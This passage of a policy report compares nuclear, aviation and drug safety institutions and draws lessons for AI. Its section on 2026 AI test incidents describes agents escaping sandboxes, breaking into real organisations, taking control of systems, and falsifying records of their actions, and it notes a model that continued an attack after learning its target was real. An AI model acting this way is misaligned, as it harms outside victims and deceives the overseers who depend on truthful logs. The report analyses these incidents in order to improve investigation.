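Wallace counts about 100 new plants cancelled after the Three Mile Island accident and 32 years without a new licence. The accident wasn't the only cause, because utilities had been cancelling reactors since 1974, when recession cut the demand for electricity and costs were rising. But it showed executives how much public trust they could lose because of another company. Barnett and King measured this shared exposure among chemical firms.

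American law also gives operators a financial stake in each other's conduct. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. These figures come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. With 95 reactors in the pool, the operators could together owe about $15 billion. Only reactors of 100 megawatts or more must contribute, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

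If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the site's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. The other $4.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, would come to about $47 million each, so a company with ten reactors would owe roughly $470 million even if its own safety record were perfect. It could protect itself only by making sure that other companies ran their plants well, which is why Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact".

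Three Mile Island did not trigger the shared payment. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of what private insurers had available at the time. The industry lost far more on cancelled plants, and no insurance pool covered those losses.

### How an inspection works

INPO evaluates plants against written standards that it develops with the industry. These standards describe excellent practice instead of the legal minimum. Ellis likens an evaluation to an "open book quiz" because plants know the criteria in advance.

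INPO sends a team of about twenty to each plant roughly every two years. When the oil spill commission described the process, a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were working staff from the industry who joined for one visit and couldn't inspect their own employer. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took up to two more to write and review its findings. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with known problems. INPO discourages checklists because it thinks they teach people to tick boxes.

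The visitors also take ideas home. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, according to its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

INPO gives its findings to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and the plant replies with the corrections it plans. Lessons that could help others are posted on a members' website without the plant's name. INPO says it keeps this information confidential because staff speak frankly about mistakes only if they trust that their answers will stay private.

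Each plant also receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and reveals every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 has to explain the grade to the others on the spot. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1 and only 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. At the conference dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. A former nuclear executive compared that grade to an Academy Award.

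A plant with a low grade also gets help. The other chief executives share the risk from a weak plant, so they may lend it experienced people, and INPO can send a specialist from a plant that does the same job particularly well. Since 2014, INPO has also tracked performance data between inspections so that it can step in before the next one.

No law makes a utility join INPO, but one that stayed out would struggle to buy the insurance its regulator demands. NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and decontaminating each site after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's own mutual insurer, provides it. The insurer sees INPO's assessments and charges well-rated plants less, which makes INPO hard to ignore. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried when the oil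 spill commission reported.

INPO can escalate a dispute from a company's chief executive to its board, and can eventually suspend the company's membership. It has no legal power to close a plant, but the NRC can close plants and impose fines. If a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO commits to making sure the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known example of this pressure is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Documents from the time support only part of the oil spill commission's account of what happened there. According to the commission, INPO criticised the company so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs, and the industry learned that INPO "has a great deal of clout".

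INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history of INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in a letter to a committee of the operating company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they gave it a grade of 5, and Pate told the company's chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". Managers responded defensively. After another visit in October 1986, INPO improved the grade slightly, to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after receiving reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

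Those reports came from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional. They told the company what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. The company's later investigation collected accounts of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everybody there was asleep. Pate had to insist before the company would let INPO read the interviews.

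So INPO had known for more than two years that Peach Bottom was badly managed but hadn't gotten the managers to change, and its visits hadn't revealed how bad the night shifts were. The oil spill commission writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant was still operating fourteen months after INPO gave it that grade.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At Philadelphia Electric's request, it formed a panel of executives from other utilities, who objected that the company wouldn't admit head office's part in the failure. In August 1987 Pate made the same criticism directly to the board's committee. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another 5. In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that plant staff had lost their jobs while nobody at head office had.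 He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

When Austin forwarded the letter, he told the NRC that it raised "no new substantive issues". By early March Austin had retired, and the chairman had announced that he would step down in April. Paquette, who became president and was about to become chairman, told the NRC that his new head of nuclear operations would review the restart plan (Paquette, 1988).

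The timing suggests that INPO's letter influenced the new appointments, but the announcement didn't mention it, and the board had other reasons to act. The plant was earning nothing, and by the time the NRC voted to let it restart in April 1989, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO and the NRC both traced the trouble to head office, but only the NRC could keep the reactors off until the company addressed it.

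### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

American plants have improved since the 1980s. By Wallace's figures, a typical plant then produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year. By 2011 it produced 91 per cent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year at each plant to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. The gains have mostly lasted, although INPO reported that emergency shutdowns rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

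Wallace was a utility executive, and his figures only compare plants before and after. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to use as a control group. The NRC also tightened inspections and training standards between 1979 and 1985, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe. INPO and the NRC both worked on operator training, so we can't tell from better training which of them deserves the credit.

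Some of the increase in output had little to do with safety. Devanney attributes much of the 1980s increase to demand catching up after the industry had built too many plants, though he also credits INPO with a good deal of it, including shorter stops for refuelling. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and owners selling at market prices lost money every day a plant sat idle. That could explain part of the later rise, but it came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s.

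*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. The model depends on assumptions about how the plants would have performed without INPO. The opinion of the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, may be better evidence, because he could have claimed the credit for his own agency. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and that it had made today's performance possible.

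INPO probably contributed substantially, although these figures don't show how much. It also had an easier task than many safety bodies would, because doing what it asks often saves utilities money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so a utility that prevents a few of them saves enough to cover its dues for years.

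### Secrecy, cost and a small industry

People who live near a nuclear plant can't look up its INPO grade, even when it is the lowest possible, as Peach Bottom's was for most of 1986. The insurer did receive INPO's reports. Pate's letter was headed "private and confidential", and outsiders can read it today because a copy ended up in the NRC's files.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Utility executives dominate INPO's board, and neither residents nor plant workers have seats of their own. INPO also has an advisory council of outsiders, such as scientists, educators and business executives.

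The NRC inspects the same plants and publishes what it finds, which is the usual answer to the secrecy objection. That answer is weaker in 2026. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to cut inspections at power plants, and that Nieh has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC does less because INPO does its job well, residents will have fewer findings to read, since they can't see INPO's.

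Devanney argues that INPO costs too much. He thinks that having no competitor has made it bloated and obsessed with paperwork. Its budget of about $110 million is around $1.2 million a year for each operating US reactor, close to what a site with one reactor pays for liability insurance. He would let plants choose among rival inspection firms if their insurers accepted the choice. This would probably lower the price, but plants could then shop for a lenient inspector, and insurers would have to detect the leniency.

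The nuclear industry's structure is a bigger obstacle to copying INPO than the cost. In a 2015 talk on why the model works and why nobody can replicate it, Ellis pointed out that utilities were regional companies with less competition between them, used essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from a visiting inspector. The industry was also small enough for all 26 chief executives to meet in one room, and INPO now has only 22 members.

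### The reactor startups

New companies are now testing how far INPO depends on those conditions. Nine companies are taking part in the US Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

None of the other eight had flatly refused. Oklo hoped to join that programme, possibly within the year. Aalo Atomics wanted to know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors before it committed, and Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open. Two companies replied without answering the question, and two didn't reply. INPO's supplier programme did include eleven reactor vendors, though, among them Westinghouse and several newer designers, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

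The startups have much less in common than the utilities of 1979 did. They are competing with different designs, and their investors want those designs kept secret. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place called this understandable and said that INPO was using confidentiality agreements to get conversations started. A company that has never run a reactor also hasn't seen what an avoided shutdown is worth, and may see INPO as more red tape. Devanney thinks the big utilities, which he believes control INPO, also have little wish to welcome competitors.

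The financial ties are weaker too. A reactor under 100 megawatts is outside the pool that shares the cost of accidents. The NRC's insurance rule applies to the companies the NRC licenses, but the Department of Energy authorises the pilot reactors. An accident at one of them would still frighten the public about all nuclear power. That would hurt the utilities, which would have had no private meeting beforehand at which to confront the startup's chief executive.

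INPO has invited the newcomers to join an advisory committee and help adapt its methods to small reactors. In January Place said INPO hadn't yet decided what support to give the pilot projects. It has little time to decide. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction since June.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

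The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed that an accident in one country could affect nuclear operators in others. Western operators had no control over how the Soviet Union ran its reactors, but they had to answer to a public that had seen one explode. In 1989 the world's operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which, like INPO, sends teams of peers to inspect plants. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, in Atlanta. That centre's members include operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China.

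WANO borrowed INPO's method but has much less leverage over its members. It has no worldwide regulator to turn to when a member ignores its advice, and its members don't all depend on a single insurer. Operators in different countries also owe very little towards each other's accidents. After an accident in the United States, the other American operators could have to pay about $15 billion, while the international compensation treaty the country has joined would add at most about $57 million.

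Fukushima exposed these limits. In March 2011 an earthquake and a 46-foot tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, belonged to WANO, which could advise it but couldn't compel it to build a higher sea wall or move its backup generators. The accident again hurt operators who had nothing to do with it. Camacho notes that it ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power.

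Stronger powers might not have prevented the accident, however, because WANO's reviews at the time concentrated on how well staff ran a plant. The site's vulnerability to a tsunami was a design problem, and Japan's regulator had not forced the company to deal with it. INPO's inspectors also specialise in operations and rely on the NRC to set design rules, so the American system could miss similar problems where the regulator's assumptions are wrong. WANO later widened its reviews to cover emergency planning and severe accidents, and made them more frequent.

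WANO faces political limits that INPO doesn't face at home. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, several utilities have moved from WANO's Moscow centre to the one in Paris, which had to take on many new plants. INPO supplies WANO with standards and event reports, but increasingly complex US export controls have forced it to share less in recent years.

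## Sharing accident and near-miss reports in aviation

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, because it removes their names. Anyone can then read many of the reports online, whereas INPO gets nuclear plant staff to report their mistakes by keeping what they say private.

In the United States, three institutions share the work of learning from accidents and near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, NASA collects confidential reports, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chooses which fixes the industry will pay for. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, helps fund NASA's system and sits on the Safety Team, but it does not control the NTSB.

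### Why aviation keeps the three apart

An accident investigator has to be free to blame the regulator. A law that took effect in 1975 separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, to which the FAA belongs. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that its task is to establish the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident. It can recommend changes but can't order them, so it has no rules of its own to defend. Courts can't admit its conclusions about cause in a suit for damages, which gives companies and crews less reason to withhold information.

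NASA's reporting system grew out of a warning that one airline didn't share with others. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew made a mistake on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly avoided crashing. United reported the incident only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. That December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made much the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The nuclear industry followed the same pattern a few years later, when a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant preceded a similar accident at Three Mile Island.

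The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, but it required pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, calls this arrangement a buffer between those who report lapses and those who police aviation.

The Safety Team could not also investigate accidents, because its members include the airlines and manufacturers whose conduct may be in question after an accident. It depends on these members for money and commitments to act. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, wrote in the industry magazine AeroSafety World (2007) that each member sends senior officials who have the authority to commit it to specific actions. He also wrote that these officials can speak freely in private, and that nobody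 may pass on sensitive data without its owner's consent.

### From one pilot's report to a change across the fleet

Suppose a captain descends too early because an approach chart is confusing, notices, and climbs again. Perhaps nobody outside the cockpit knows. She sends NASA a form, and two analysts with long experience in aviation read it within five working days. They group it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether it needs closer study. If it does, one of them may call her to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries her name, which is her proof that she reported, and destroys the original. A coded version without her name goes into the public database.

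She may need that strip if the FAA learns of the descent some other way. The agency can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- Her mistake was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unqualified to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the event, or of the day she knew or should have known about it.

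A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the report itself against the person who filed it, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. This immunity covers only one person's honest mistake and gives an airline no protection after a crash.

If a report shows that a chart could mislead other crews, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, but it can't require them to act. In 2023 it told the FAA that two charts, one of them for controllers, gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by 5 October. By the end of 2023 NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from 2.07 million reports, about one for every 280.

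Reports have risen from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. This increase does not establish a trend in safety, because reporting is voluntary and the promise of immunity is one reason people report.

Larger changes, such as new equipment in every cockpit, go through the Safety Team. Its first group of analysts studied ten well-documented accidents in which crews had flown a working aircraft into the ground. They set out each accident as a chain of events, noted what had gone wrong at each step, and proposed 106 possible fixes. A second group assessed whether the industry could build each fix, pay for it, use it in daily operations and finish it on time. They also considered whether it would need a long regulatory process and whether the public would accept it. The best fixes, and the best ones for landing accidents, became 13 projects, each with a plan showing who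 would do what, by when and at what cost.

A permanent group of analysts ranks the projects by giving each past accident a severity score and estimating how much of that accident's risk each project would remove. In an invented example, three accidents have severities of 10, 5 and 1. A project that removes 60 per cent of the risk of the worst accident and 20 per cent of the risk of the next scores 6 + 1 = 7 out of 16, or about 44 per cent. Another project that prevents only the mildest accident scores 1 out of 16, or about 6 per cent. The first project is better value unless it costs more than seven times as much.

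The team added near misses to this ranking late, when its group on runway collisions became the first to work from incidents as well as accidents. After that, a report like the captain's could count towards a project before a fatal accident happened.

### The 80 per cent target

The Safety Team was a response to a run of crashes. In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2000 that if the rate didn't fall, growth in flying could bring nine fatal airline accidents a year by 2007. Airlines and manufacturers had formed a coalition, and the FAA and NASA joined forces with it in 1997. The organisers decided that the plan wouldn't work without the military and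 the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Membership is voluntary, and the team has one chair from industry and one from government.

By September 2007 the team had finished about 40 of its 65 projects and estimated the reduction in risk at 73 per cent. Matthews puts the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings at more than $670 million a year. NHTSA (2016), the car-safety regulator, later reported that the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a 95 per cent fall in deaths per passenger over twenty years.

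None of these numbers isolates the team's effect. The 73 per cent figure is the team's own estimate of the risk its projects had removed. NHTSA credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". According to Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*, new technology has helped to lower the accident rate with each generation of jets, though a manufacturer has an obvious interest in that explanation. The commission also chose its target at the end of an exceptionally bad spell, when some improvement was likely anyway. The team measured progress against a full decade, 1987 to 1996, which only partly addresses this problem.

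There is also no good comparison group, because nearly the whole US industry took part and China committed to 27 of the team's measures. Nobody can say how much of the credit the team deserves, but it is probably a fair share, because the team targeted the kinds of accident that killed the most people.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can report only hazards they know about. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

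The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, a long-standing practice that saves the agency from hiring thousands of engineers. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing, which would have had to pay for a redesign, had this information years before the first crash and hadn't told the FAA.

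After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That November, an American captain complained to NASA's reporting system that the manual was badly inadequate. By then the remaining step was to ground the aircraft, which neither NASA nor the Safety Team could do.

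AI developers mostly test their own models, much as Boeing tested its own aircraft. The aviation-style regulator that Amodei has proposed could end up relying on these developers, as the FAA relied on Boeing, if it lacked expertise of its own.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American air accident since 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

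Investigators then counted earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners around the airport. FlightGlobal reported 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024, and the magazine FLYING noted that 85 of them were extremely close. Homendy said the numbers came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time".

Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explained that the industry's shared data programme had produced conflicting estimates of the close encounters. The NTSB had to form a group to work out which warning signs existed, who could see them and what anyone had done with them. Despite these difficulties with the data, the NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to review helicopter routes and available data regularly, its decision to put the route so near a runway approach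 and its failure to act on recommendations.

Collecting reports had worked, but nobody with power over the route had used them properly. The Safety Team's ranking method may not help much with this kind of hazard, because it weights risks by past accidents and so gives little weight to a kind of crash that hasn't happened for years. In its first decade, the team left midair collisions to a group for "remaining" risks. The investigator blamed the FAA plainly, which it could do because it doesn't answer to the FAA.

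### The AI test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off.

OpenAI's August technical report describes several near misses. In May, agents stuck on tasks they couldn't complete began leaving each other messages on an internal system, and some reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders shut the system down after finding that agents had taken control of it. Testing resumed two days later, and agents got out again the next day. They were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI didn't detect anything suspicious until 19 July. The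 company accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. As at Reagan National, the people with authority to stop the activity hadn't understood what the records showed.

Public disclosure did prompt others to check. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, and a week later its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported unauthorised actions by a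 Claude model to which it had deliberately given internet access.

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet although the models had been told they were not. It also listed how its case differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, after closer study suggested that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Airlines and manufacturers also misjudge their own accidents, which is why the NTSB determines the cause itself.

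### Outside investigators by invitation

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study the Hugging Face attack, and two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its planned fixes. METR took no fee and declared that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

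METR also acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its findings. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. The objection is too harsh on the findings, which are detailed and unflattering to OpenAI's models, but it is sound about the terms, because an investigator that needs an invitation has to consider whether it will be invited again. Anthropic later offered METR broader terms, with eight weeks that could be extended, access to staff, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

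METR has also tried something closer to aviation's pooled data. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, and in May 2026 it documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is similar to the Safety Team's arrangement, in which firms share more when nobody will use the data to rank them.

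### Protecting those who report and holding firms to account

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both companies in an inquiry that includes safety incidents.

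Developers could fairly complain that this punishes companies for being candid. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and both companies now face official inquiries. A rival that hasn't yet searched its records may decide not to.

NASA's rules wouldn't have protected them, though, because the waiver excludes accidents and Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. The waiver also shields individuals from a penalty but leaves the regulator free to investigate by other means. Victims have a claim to be told as well, since an organisation can't repair the damage from a break-in it doesn't know about. Anonymity would also be hard to arrange for a company, because so few firms build frontier models that an expert could often guess which one a report described. NASA, by contrast, received 106,087 reports in 2023 from across American aviation.

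The aviation precedent supports strong protection for employees who report incidents, and perhaps a waiver of fines for a firm that promptly reports a near miss that harmed no one outside the firm. It offers little support for shielding a firm after its model has done damage, and none for shielding a firm that hid the event.

California has adopted part of this approach. Since January 2026, state law has protected employees who assess critical safety risks and report concerns, and a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million (CalMatters, 2025). Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. But O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so most near misses need not be reported. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.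 It might apply to OpenAI's case, because METR found agents falsifying records of their own actions. The public will see only an anonymised annual summary, first due in 2027.

### What an AI near miss would have to record

Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but an AI developer's staff may learn of one involving an agent only by searching old records, as Anthropic did with its January incident. A useful report would therefore include how many runs the developer searched and how, so that readers can judge whether the search was careful enough to find other incidents. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

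*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, such as its training; the circumstances, such as malicious instructions hidden in an email; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

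The incidents of 2026 suggest some additions to these reports. Anthropic's models had internet access although their instructions said they had none, so a report should give both the model's intended access and its actual access. OpenAI's staff saw alarms and let the test run on, so a report should also list each warning, who received it and what they decided. Developers need to store the logs where the model can't change them. METR found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

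Developers should also keep the exact version of the model involved in an incident so that investigators can rerun it. Aviation investigators cannot repeat a flight with the same crew and one instrument changed, but Anthropic could restart its models partway through an incident and change the evidence they saw. One model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, which Anthropic treated as encouraging in July. When researchers re-ran that model from points before it stopped, it continued the attack most of the time.

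## Proof of safety before sale in medicine

Industries learn from incident reports about dangers in products that people already use. Drug regulators look for dangers earlier, by requiring a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The US Congress imposed this requirement through two laws, passed in 1938 and 1962. Both bills had stalled until a disaster revived them, and each disaster also changed the bill's contents.

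### The elixir of 1937

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels on drugs, and a 1912 amendment extended the ban to false claims about what a drug could treat, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. Neither law required anyone to test a drug. The American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body, had already set up a council in 1905 to evaluate drugs for its members. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) called this the largest such programme outside government.

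In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked very well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" without testing it for toxicity. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

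The AMA handled the science well. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to it on 11 October, three days before anyone told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its laboratory identified the poison, and it warned the public through newspapers and radio. But it had no power to make Massengill submit the elixir before selling it, and it had to ask the company by telegram what the bottles contained. It also couldn't get the bottles back, so the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find them. One salesman in Texas told them where his supplies had gone only after state authorities jailed him. The FDA recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

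The FDA's legal position was hardly stronger than the AMA's. Selling an untested poison was legal, so the agency seized the stock for misbranding, because an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one had none. Ballentine writes that the FDA could not have charged Massengill with anything if the company had called the product a "solution".

A bill to replace the 1906 law had sat in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. The deaths got it passed and led Congress to add a section requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe for the use on its label. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes this as a shift in the agency's job from confiscating bad drugs to evaluating new ones. The law had two gaps that mattered later. A company didn't have to show that its drug worked, and it could start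 selling if the FDA hadn't rejected the application within 180 days.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, according to Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*.

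The 1938 law kept thalidomide off the American market because the FDA was still reviewing the application when the drug's harm became known, but American patients still received it. Richardson-Merrell, the company that wanted to sell it, had given more than 2.5 million tablets for clinical trials to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 people. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that at least 207 of them were pregnant and that 17 of these women later reported having deformed babies.

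Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, mostly concerned with prices. At his hearings, which began in 1959, critics alleged that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs and used exaggerated claims to sell them at high prices. Kefauver later said the bill had been losing momentum, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide. Kingdon's theory of policy windows describes this kind of move, although Kefauver had designed the bill for a different problem. Congress passed a heavily revised version that October. According to *Orphans in the Market*, most of the clauses meant to increase price competition had been removed.

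The new law required companies to prove that a drug did what they claimed, and it gave the FDA control over how they tested drugs on people. It also removed the 180-day limit, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had failed to act. Anyone designing the 30-day pre-release review proposed for AI also has to decide what happens if the reviewers haven't finished in time.

In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. They have a point about proof of effectiveness, since thalidomide worked well against nausea. The law's control over trials, though, did address the way the drug had reached 20,000 Americans. However, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out that thalidomide doesn't cause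 birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so a company could have run the obvious animal tests and passed.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company now begins with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing the drug on people. The FDA can order changes or stop the trials at any point. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, to find a dose that people tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease and look for early signs of benefit.

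Phase 3 is much larger. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, often a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. The FDA then reviews the evidence, aiming to finish within ten months for most drugs and six for those that address an unmet medical need. According to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014), drugs in the 1990s typically took about seven and a half years to get from the first human test to approval.

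The phases limit the damage from a bad drug, because researchers expose thousands of people only after a few dozen or a few hundred have taken it safely. Even phase 3 can miss a rare harm, though. If a drug injures a proportion r of the people who take it, the chance that a trial of n people contains no injury at all is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

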